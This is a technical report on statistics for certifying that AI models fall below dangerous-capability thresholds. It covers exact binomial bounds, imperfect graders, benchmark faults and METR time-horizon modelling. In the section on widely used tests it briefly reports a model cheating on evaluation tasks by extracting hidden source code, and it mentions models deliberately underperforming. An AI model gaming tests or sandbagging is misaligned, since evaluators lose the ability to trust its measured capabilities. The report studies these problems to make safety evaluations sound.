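Clustered standard errors do not help when a log has no successes. Every result equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero, as is the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe this as an example of a wider problem with intervals based on the normal approximation. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 92.5 per cent of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and clustering did not correct this.

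The error can be much larger for a certificate than those averages suggest. Suppose evaluators run 59 trials with a threshold of 5 per cent and see one success. The normal approximation puts the upper bound at 4.5 per cent, so they certify the model. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 5 per cent would succeed at most once, and so be certified, in 20 per cent of such tests, which is four times the intended limit.

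Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval too wide. Their advice is sensible for benchmark scores, where an interval may miss slightly more often at some true rates if it misses less often at others. But a certificate needs a guarantee at the threshold itself. With the Wilson bound, evaluators could certify a model after 52 clean trials, a result that a model at the threshold would produce 6.9 per cent of the time. The Bayesian bound requires 58 clean trials, which lowers that figure to 5.1 per cent, but only the exact bound keeps it within the limit.

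A model's score changes when the same test is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They tested 12 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it), and repeated each test ten times. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable. One model averaged 31.4 per cent but scored as low as 28.8, so a single test could have put it above or below a threshold of 30 per cent.

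Evaluators who ignore this noise will issue more false certificates and more false alarms, while those who allow for it will leave more logs undecided. Repeating runs reduces the noise, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 repeats and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Repeats also don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repeats remove at most two thirds of the variance, however many are run.

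### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The sensitivity of a grader is the probability that it marks a real success as a success. Its specificity is the probability that it marks a real failure as a failure. Recorded successes are a mixture of real ones that the grader caught and failures that it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

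true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In the paper's example, a grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, so its raw scores are too high when the true rate is below 75 per cent and too low above that. On dangerous tasks, where the true rate is usually low, such a grader would cause false alarms. A grader with high specificity and low sensitivity would cause false certificates.

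For a conservative bound, evaluators should insert the values that are least favourable to a certificate. These are the lowest credible sensitivity and a specificity of 1, which means that no recorded success was spurious. The formula then reduces to a division:

upper bound on the true rate = upper bound on the observed rate / lowest credible sensitivity.

Setting the specificity to 1 makes certificates harder to obtain if the grader marks some failures as successes. But people can check the recorded successes by hand, and a log that might qualify for a certificate has few of them. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with many real failures.

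If a grader detects only 60 per cent of successes, a model at the 5 per cent threshold appears to succeed 3 per cent of the time. Evaluators then need 99 trials with no recorded successes instead of 59.

| Share of successes the grader catches | Clean trials needed | Chance of a false certificate if evaluators stop at 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 84% | 70 | 8.0% |
| 60% | 99 | 17% |
| 48% | 124 | 24% |
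| 18% | 332 | 59% |

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines exact matching, in which software compares an answer with a reference text. Exact matching missed 48 of 115 correct answers, mostly because they were paraphrased, incomplete or compared with a faulty reference, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Its estimated sensitivity is 58 per cent, but the true figure could be lower because the estimate comes from a sample of 115 answers. To keep the total risk of a false certificate at 5 per cent, evaluators could allow 2.5 per cent for overestimating the sensitivity and 2.5 per cent for chance results in the trials. The lowest credible sensitivity is then about 49 per cent, and a certificate requires about 150 clean trials.

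*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to build a test of the danger null. The test converts the threshold on the true rate into a threshold on the rate that the grader reports, then lowers that second threshold to allow for sampling error in the trials and in a small set of human-labelled results. When the grader is good enough, the test has more power than one that uses the human labels alone.

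However, its allowance for error in the grader's sensitivity is a normal approximation based on the estimated sensitivity. If the grader catches all ten known successes in the labelled set, the estimate is 100 per cent and the allowance is zero, although the data are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues found the same fault in ordinary scores. An exact lower bound on the sensitivity avoids this fault but requires more trials.

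### When a grader's error rates do not carry over

All these corrections need a sensitivity that applies to the model being tested. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the share of successes differs between the labelled results and the test, provided that the grader's two error rates are the same in both. For agents, the evidence suggests that they may not be.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three automatic graders on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing runs with expert labels. The graders' sensitivities were 84 to 88 per cent on the shortest third of runs but only 18 to 48 per cent on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and do not claim that length alone caused the drop. If the same drop occurs on dangerous tasks, graders will be least sensitive on serious attacks, because these take many steps. Evaluators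 who measured a sensitivity of 84 per cent on short runs would require 70 clean trials. If the true sensitivity on long runs is 18 per cent, a model at the 5 per cent threshold passes that test 53 per cent of the time.

A grader's error rates also differ between the models it grades. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on a set of biology questions, this value was 0.38 when a grader marked one model's answers and 0.09 when it marked another's. At 0.09, the correction magnifies an error in the observed rate about elevenfold. In Fiedler's study, using one model's error rates for both could reverse the comparison, so that the worse model came out ahead with apparent confidence.

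When people have time to label some of the runs, Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit. People label a random sample of runs, each chosen with a known probability, and the analyst uses the differences between their labels and the predicted outcomes to correct the average over all runs. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. In the paper's partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the ordinary correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, even though it used the grader's exact average error rates. With the audit, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

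When the automatic grader has recorded no successes, auditing it takes as much labelling as running the 59-trial test without a grader. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the runs were missed successes, people must label 59 random runs and find no successes. The grader therefore saves work only if evaluators have some other reason to trust its sensitivity.

If nobody has checked the grader on some kinds of run, the defensible way to report the success rate is as a range. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the graders' error rates are unknown for 20 per cent of runs, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5 per cent, if all those runs failed, to 64.5 per cent, if they all succeeded. The true rate in the simulation is 52.5 per cent, but extrapolating from short runs gives 43.1 per cent, which is below the range. A certificate should use the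 top of the range.

Evaluators can reduce uncertainty about the true rate by assuming limits on the grader's error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives limits on the true rate from limits on sensitivity and specificity, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones under such limits. Neither approach can make a certificate valid if the assumed limits are wrong, so evaluators need separate evidence for them.

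### Faults in widely used tests

Some scoring errors come from a benchmark's own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the automatic tests required implementation details that the task description did not, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

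These faults lower scores and so make false certificates more likely. They affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and if no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had by then reached 80.9 per cent. A monitor who saw scores level off could have attributed this to the models rather than to the faulty tasks.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on memorised release notes. Such memorisation raises scores and can cause false alarms. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In a later audit, *Separating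 signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and warned that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases.

Deciding what should count as a success is sometimes difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

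| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

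Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 100 hours. Under METR's usual rule, the whole interval lies below the threshold, and the model would get a certificate. If evaluators leave out the cheating runs, the verdict is undecided. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring what a model can do without cheating, but it has a weakness as a basis for a certificate, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. Evaluators don't know whether it could, so a conservative analysis treats those runs as possible successes. Here that raises the estimate to 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so the verdict has to be undecided. Raising an alarm based on that estimate would be as wrong as issuing a certificate.

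### How robust estimators can hide a rare success

Statisticians have a large toolbox for data that contain errors, and much of it goes back to a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It describes the log as a mixture,

F = (1 − ε)G + εH,

where G is the distribution of sound results, H is any distribution whatever and ε is the share of bad entries. A good estimator should stay close to the right value for G without knowing H. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of bad entries that can drive the estimate to any value at all.

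Suppose ten attempts at a task with partial credit are scored 12, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 95, where the 95 is a typing error. The mean is 24.1, and its breakdown point is a single entry because one bad entry can move it by any amount. The median is 16.5 and breaks down only when half the entries are bad. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of results from each end and averages the rest. With the top and bottom tenth removed, it is 16.75 and breaks down only when more than a tenth of the entries are bad. To compute a median of means, analysts divide the log into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. With five blocks of two, in the order listed, it is also 16.5 and breaks down only when at least three blocks contain bad entries.

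Now suppose the 95 is correct, because the model found a way to do something dangerous on one attempt in ten. The robust estimates are the same as before, so none of them reflects it. They discount a small minority of results that disagree with the rest, and a dangerous capability often first appears as such a minority.

The effect is more drastic with pass or fail results, where the median is zero whenever fewer than half the runs succeed. If a model passes 4 of 40 runs, a mean that trims a tenth of the results from each end discards all four passes and is also zero. At a success rate of 10 per cent, a median of means with five runs per block will usually be zero in a long log, because 59 per cent of blocks contain no success. Yet an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts with a model at that success rate has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

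*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, already uses such a summary. It runs each task three times and reports the run with the median reward. For the model Hy3, the three complete rounds scored 11.2, 12.1 and 12.2 per cent, but the reported score was 9.8 per cent, lower than any of them. For another model, the reported score was above the average of the three rounds. These differences hardly matter for a ranking of coding agents. But in a danger test with pass or fail results, if a model succeeds in one run in ten, the median of three runs would be a success on only 2.8 per cent of tasks.

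Unstable tasks are common, too. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated 32 coding tests five times with a mid-range model. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The median would turn each of those 16 into a plain pass or fail.

Robust averages are still useful for quantities such as the time skilled people need for a task, where an extreme value is more likely to be a mistake than a warning. For a model's successes on dangerous tasks, someone should look at any outlier before a formula removes it.

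### Assuming the worst about the bad entries

A safer way to handle bad entries is to count them against the certificate. Suppose a log has k recorded successes and at most c wrong entries. In the worst case, all c are successes recorded as failures, so evaluators compute the exact upper bound as if there had been k + c successes. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a log with no recorded successes and two doubtful entries needs 124 trials, the same as a log with two recorded successes and no doubtful entries.

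More trials do not help much if the number of bad entries grows with the log. When up to 2 per cent of entries may be wrong, 93 clean trials are enough, since at most one of them can be bad. At 4 per cent, evaluators need over a thousand. At 5 per cent no number is enough, because the bad entries alone could conceal that a model is at the threshold, and repairing the log is a better use of money than running more trials.

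This bound assumes that errors fall where they do the most damage, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose 100 runs record no successes, but up to five of them may be faulty. If faults occur at random, regardless of a run's outcome, at least 95 runs are sound and the upper bound on the success rate is 3.1 per cent. If all five could be hidden successes, the upper bound is 10.2 per cent. Evaluators should use the lower figure only if they can explain why the faults are unrelated to success. Faults caused by a power cut might be unrelated. Those caused by a time limit are not, because the limit removes long runs in which a model may be making progress. Nor are errors from the SWE-bench tests, which reject working solutions that look different from the expected one.

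### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. If evaluators give it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts, its score understates its capability. Poor elicitation never overstates it, because a better setup could only have raised the best result they obtained. If the scoring is sound, an alarm is therefore valid even when elicitation was poor, but a certificate may not be.

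The effect can be larger than any of the sampling errors above. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of tasks with a simple scaffold and 34.9 per cent with one that had more features. Evaluators who had tried only the second scaffold would have underestimated the model's score by almost half. The number of attempts also matters. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 52.9 per cent with five.

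Time limits work the same way. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and recorded unfinished ones as wrong, reasoning that this reflects real use. That is reasonable for a company choosing an assistant, but an attacker can let the model run for longer.

Weak elicitation affects the calculation in the same way as a grader that misses successes. If a setup draws out only 55 per cent of the success rate that a model could reach, as the weaker scaffold did with Devstral-2, a model at the 5 per cent threshold appears to succeed 2.75 per cent of the time, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 59 to 108. If the grader also misses 40 per cent of successes, it rises to 181. The 55 per cent may be too high, since nobody knows whether the better scaffold was the best possible. Evaluators can check a grader's sensitivity against human labels, but they have no labels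 for what a model would have done with better tools, so developers cover this error with a safety margin. A model that deliberately underperforms also lowers its score, by an amount that evaluators cannot work out from the log.

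## When the assumed statistical model is wrong

Turning a log into an estimate requires a statistical model, even if the log is perfectly scored. For a pass rate, the statistical model assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. For a time horizon, it also includes a fitted success curve, whose true shape nobody knows. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary by chance if the statistical model were right. It makes no allowance for the statistical model being wrong, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value.

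More data can make this worse. Suppose the 95 per cent interval for a horizon extends a factor of two in each direction, and the wrong curve halves the estimate. An AI model exactly at the threshold would then get a certificate 62 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Using four times as many tasks would halve the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale, but the estimate would still be half the true value, so the AI model would get a certificate 99 per cent of the time. These percentages are this report's own calculations, using a normal approximation for the logarithm of the horizon.

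### How METR tested its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a study of how far its time horizons depend on modelling choices. Its test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours, and each AI model usually attempts each task eight times. METR assumes that the chance of completing a task of length t is

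p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

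The bootstrap measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. But every repetition uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths, so the interval doesn't account for errors in either.

The bootstrap also did not account for a mistake in METR's software. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised large values of β. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to stabilise estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 per cent. The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem because each repetition applied the same penalty.

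Making the curve shallower is like flattening a straight line through a plot of success against task length, which rotates the line about the middle of the data. A strong AI model's line crosses 50 per cent to the right of the middle, among the long tasks, so the rotation moves that crossing further right. A weak AI model's crossing is to the left of the middle and moves further left. The 80 per cent crossing is usually to the left of the middle too, so it also moves left. Consistent with this, METR found that the penalty had tended to raise the 50 per cent horizons of strong AI models and lower those of weak ones, and that it had lowered the 80 per cent horizons of both.

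METR then tried other curves. One gave all AI models the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5 per cent to allow for careless mistakes on easy tasks. A third was a Weibull curve, which comes from the statistics of survival times. METR also fitted non-parametric curves, which follow the data without a fixed formula. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

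METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and measuring how well it predicted the omitted results. The version with a common slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. The standard curve, the Weibull curve and one of the non-parametric curves did similarly well, so this comparison gives little reason to rule any of them out.

The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changes most AI models' 50 per cent horizons by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks caused almost all of the drop, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows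 how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 15 min | about 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull curve | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |

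(The approximate values are own arithmetic from percentage changes that METR published.)

When evaluators are deciding whether to issue a certificate, the higher estimate is the conservative one. METR's standard curve is therefore conservative for the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6, where it gives the highest value in the table. It is not conservative for the 80 per cent horizon, where a common slope gives a value about a third higher. Because the same fitted curve can be conservative for one statistic and not for another, evaluators have to check the direction of the error for the number they compare with the threshold.

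METR found that reasonable choices generally kept its estimates within the published intervals, with exceptions among older AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that can only rise and is shared by all the AI models. Their estimates predicted held-out task families better than the common-slope version of METR's formula on all 12 measures.

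The flexible curve is nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning these tasks are about equally hard for AI models. It therefore gives substantially different estimates for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates lie outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest AI models, the fits nearly coincide, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks, once someone builds them, will follow the same line.

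### Better performance must never make an AI model look safer

In another check on Opus 4.6, METR changed the log so that the AI model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left all other results unchanged. The altered results were strictly better, yet the estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If a regulator had set a threshold of 10 hours, this improvement would have moved the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

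The cause is the way the logistic curve treats easy tasks. On the altered log, β is above 0.9, and the curve predicts that the AI model will fail a one-minute task about 3 times in 1,000. On the real log, β is about 0.6 and the predicted failure rate is about 20 in 1,000 (own arithmetic from the published horizons). Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. These failures are so unlikely under the steep curve that a shallower one fits better, and a shallower curve raises a strong AI model's 50 per cent horizon. A developer could therefore lower the estimate by training the AI model not to make careless mistakes on trivial tasks, without changing its performance on long ones.

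The same thing can happen with hard tasks. METR warned in a January 2026 note that better results on tasks that an AI model solves only 20 per cent of the time can lower its 80 per cent horizon. This case is more worrying for a monitor because an AI model that has just begun to solve the hardest tasks could appear less capable than before.

In a test for a certificate, better performance should never make an AI model look safer. Changing any failure in the log to a success may raise the upper bound that evaluators compare with the threshold or leave it unchanged, but must not lower it. The exact binomial bound meets this requirement because it rises with every extra success.

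METR's curve can also satisfy this rule if evaluators use earlier logs to fix the slope beforehand. The best-fitting h then makes the weighted number of predicted successes equal the weighted number observed, so an extra success can only raise h. A shared slope had the lowest prediction error in METR's comparison, so on this evidence evaluators would not have to give up accuracy to follow the rule.

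Before using a procedure, evaluators can test it by simulating logs, changing failures to successes, and checking whether any bound falls. Passing this check does not make a procedure good, since one that always gives a horizon of one hour would pass.

### Noise in the task lengths

METR fits its curve as if the recorded length of each task were exact, but it estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of the true length. When METR has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's estimate, and 80 per cent of those estimates are within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 per cent of tasks have lengths estimated this way.

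Random errors in an explanatory variable flatten the fitted slope, an effect called attenuation. Let the true relation be

y = a + bx + e,

where x is the true log length of a task, y is the outcome and e is random variation. Evaluators record w = x + u, where the error u is unrelated to x and e. If they fit a straight line to y and w, its slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The covariance is b Var(x), because u has nothing to do with y. The variance of w is Var(x) + Var(u). So

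fitted slope = b × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)).

The fraction is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, so it is below 1 whenever there is any noise. Zhao (2026) uses the same fraction to work out how errors in METR's human times affect another quantity estimated from METR's data, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

How much noise flattens the slope depends on the range of task lengths. METR puts the standard deviation of an expert's error at 1.05 on the natural-log scale. If true log lengths were spread evenly, noise of that size would reduce the slope by only 9 per cent for tasks of one second to 30 hours, but by 53 per cent for tasks of 1 to 30 hours. Both percentages are my own calculations for a straight line, so they are only a rough guide to METR's curve. The strongest AI models solve nearly all the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine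 where their curves fall. This may be why METR found that noise had little effect on 50 per cent horizons before Opus 4.5.

METR estimated the size of the bias with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Estimate how much noise the recorded task lengths already contain.
2. Add more noise of the same kind, make 200 noisy copies of the data at each level and fit the curve to every copy.
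3. Fit a trend to the way the horizon changes as the noise increases. METR used an exponential trend.
4. Follow that trend backwards, past the real data, to the point where the noise would be zero.

For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80 per cent horizon by 9 per cent, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

METR warns against relying on these figures. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50 per cent horizon rose by between 0 and 150 per cent in the middle 95 per cent of simulations. Applying METR's formula to those two extremes gives corrected horizons of 12 hours and 4 hours 48 minutes (own arithmetic). METR likewise says it cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent.

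The result also depends on the shape of the trend. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that the right shape is known for simple linear regression but not for most other settings. If the signal and noise variances are equal, the fitted slope is half the true slope, and doubling the noise variance reduces it to a third. Extrapolating back to zero noise with an exponential trend through those two points recovers only three quarters of the true slope (own arithmetic).

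Zhao adds that SIMEX can correct for a bias that does not exist. The formula above assumes that recorded lengths scatter around the true ones. If the true lengths scatter around the recorded ones instead, as might happen when an expert gives several similar tasks the same round figure, the slope of a straight line is not attenuated. SIMEX makes a correction anyway, because adding noise still changes the estimate. In two of Zhao's examples, which concern the gap between two success curves, it overshot by 5.5 and 9.9 per cent.

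Evaluators should not certify an AI model on the basis of a correction this uncertain. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) suggests instead using the correction to see how the result changes over a range of plausible noise levels. When deciding on a certificate, evaluators would then use the least favourable result. They would leave the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, since noise may not have inflated it. They would raise the 80 per cent horizon by half, because METR finds it hard to rule out an increase of that size.

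### Different explanations of the same data

Even a very long log would leave some modelling questions open. A falling success curve could arise because an AI model is equally likely to fail at every stage of a task. It could also arise if the risk of failure grows or shrinks as the task goes on, provided that tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty. Zhao proves that when β is below 1, all three explanations can produce exactly the same curve.

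Different assumptions about how the risk of failure changes during a task imply different levels of danger, even for the same curve. Suppose β = 0.8 and an attacker makes two attempts at a task whose length equals the 50 per cent horizon. In Zhao's examples, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent if the risk of failure shrinks during the task, 64 per cent if it is constant and 57 per cent if it grows (own arithmetic from Zhao's formulas). Repeated runs of the same tasks can narrow that range, but more tasks with one run each cannot. Evaluators who have no repeated runs should use the highest figure.

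METR's data are also not enough to determine which curve capability growth is following. METR estimates each horizon without using release dates, so the growth trend is a separate statistical model fitted to the estimates. Critics have found that several growth curves fit these data about equally well but diverge sharply beyond them.

For example, suppose one trajectory doubles every four months, while on another each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Both start at the same level and meet again after 20 months. In between, they never differ by more than 26 per cent, far less than the error in a single horizon estimate. Over the following year, the steady trajectory grows 8-fold and the accelerating one about 34-fold (own arithmetic).

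METR accepts that there is little data on how growth might accelerate. In its January note, METR says that changing the assumption about acceleration alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in a forecast by the AI Futures Project. METR stands by its estimate of the long-run growth rate, which depends little on the horizon of any single AI model. But a certificate concerns one AI model and has to last until the next test. Evaluators who use a growth curve to schedule that test should assume the fastest growth consistent with the data.

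### Taking the worst bound over several models

The most direct remedy is to calculate an upper bound under each of several statistical models and compare the highest with the threshold. Before seeing the results, evaluators list every model they consider plausible. They remove a model only if the data clearly contradict it, and compute a 95 per cent upper bound from each of the others.

If the true model is on the list, the highest bound is at least as high as the true model's bound. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most 5 per cent however long the list is, and evaluators need no correction for multiple tests. Removing models that fail a check of fit adds some risk, because evaluators may remove the true one. If each check has at most a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a correct model, the total chance of a false certificate is at most 6 per cent.

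Choosing the statistical model with the lowest prediction error gives no such guarantee. For Opus 4.6, that model uses a common slope and gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, but METR's standard curve predicts nearly as well and gives 12 hours. Rough agreement between statistical models is not enough either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a logistic curve with an exponential one on a set of mathematics problems. The two curves ranked AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This is close enough for ranking AI models, but a certificate may depend on a 20 per cent difference in the horizon.

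Allowing for more possible models leaves more claims undecided, and a simulation from another field gives some idea of how many. *NEURONDISCOVER* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs simulated experiments to find out how substances move through brain fluid. The agent accepts a claim only if every explanation still compatible with the data supports it. When the number of candidate explanations rose from 11 to 88, the agent settled 3.4 claims per simulated world instead of 4.0, while the share of accepted claims that were false stayed close to 5 per cent. A limit on computing time caused some of the drop in settled claims, so the effect of caution alone may be smaller.

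If every statistical model on the list is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing the true model from the list in half of the simulated worlds. In an estimated 88 per cent of those worlds, the data eventually contradicted every remaining model, which triggered an alarm. The share of false claims rose from 5 to 8 per cent, because in the other cases a wrong model fitted the data well enough to avoid rejection.

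Evaluators should likewise return an undecided verdict when no model fits, instead of going back to the least bad one. They should expect to catch fewer errors than the simulated agent did, because it could choose experiments that would distinguish between the explanations, whereas METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. All the candidate curves could be wrong beyond that length, and no result would show it.

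### Assuming only that longer tasks are harder

Evaluators can also drop the curve and assume only that success does not become more likely as tasks get longer. If the threshold is a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, an AI model at or above it has at least a 50 per cent chance of completing a randomly chosen task that takes ten hours or less. Evaluators can test this danger null with the exact binomial test, using tasks just under ten hours long and one run per task.

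With 10 unrelated tasks, they can issue a certificate if the AI model completes at most one. With 20 tasks, they can allow up to five successes. This test follows the design rule and is unaffected by careless mistakes on short tasks, but it has little power when long tasks are scarce. An AI model that completes 30 per cent of such tasks would get a certificate only 15 per cent of the time with 10 tasks and 42 per cent of the time with 20 (own arithmetic). Zhao's confidence intervals were likewise too wide to be informative when the analysis assumed only that the curve falls.

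A method of this kind gives no answer beyond the range of the data. METR could not compute a noise-corrected 50 per cent horizon with one of its non-parametric curves, because on some of the noisier copies the curve never fell to 50 per cent. This is a drawback for someone who wants a number for every AI model, but it is appropriate for a certificate. If an AI model solves most of the longest tasks available, its upper limit has not been measured, and the verdict should be undecided.

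Noisy task lengths are also a problem here. A task recorded as nine hours may really take 20, in which case failing it would be no evidence about ten-hour tasks. With METR's figure for expert error, the 95 per cent upper bound on a task's true length is 5.6 times the estimate. To keep that bound below a ten-hour threshold, evaluators would have to use tasks with estimates below about 1 hour 45 minutes, and an AI model somewhat below the threshold would pass many of those. If three people have been timed completing a task, the factor falls to 2.1 and the limit rises to about 4 hours 45 minutes (own arithmetic from METR's noise estimates). Timing more people on tasks near the threshold would therefore make certificates easier to obtain without making them less reliable.

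The remaining assumption, that models succeed less often on longer tasks, can also be false. METR's January note mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI model's success rate on it, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time humans needed was a poor predictor of models' success at understanding videos. In such areas, failure on ten-hour tasks is weak evidence of failure on longer ones. Evaluators can instead define the threshold as a pass rate on a particular set of dangerous tasks. They can then no longer compare results across tests, but they don't need to assume anything about task length.

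### Assuming more noise than expected

When evaluators are unsure how noisy their measurements are, they can use the highest credible value, because assuming too little noise can lead to too many false decisions. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, an agent that assumed the correct amount of noise made at least one false decision in 3.1 per cent of test sequences, within the intended limit of 5 per cent. The researchers then doubled the true noise covariance, which measures the size of the errors and how they vary together, without changing the agent's assumption, and the figure rose to 18.4 per cent.

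The agent also appeared to do better, settling 4.6 claims per simulated world instead of 4.0. The alarm that had detected missing explanations still went off in only 2.8 per cent of cases, up from 1.2. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate of the noise, for example from repeated measurements, because the number of settled claims does not reveal the problem.

Erring on the side of caution requires a manageable amount of extra data. If evaluators assume twice the true variance in a simple test with normally distributed errors, the chance of falsely certifying a system at the threshold falls from 5 to 1 per cent. To keep 80 per cent power, they need about 62 per cent more data (own arithmetic).

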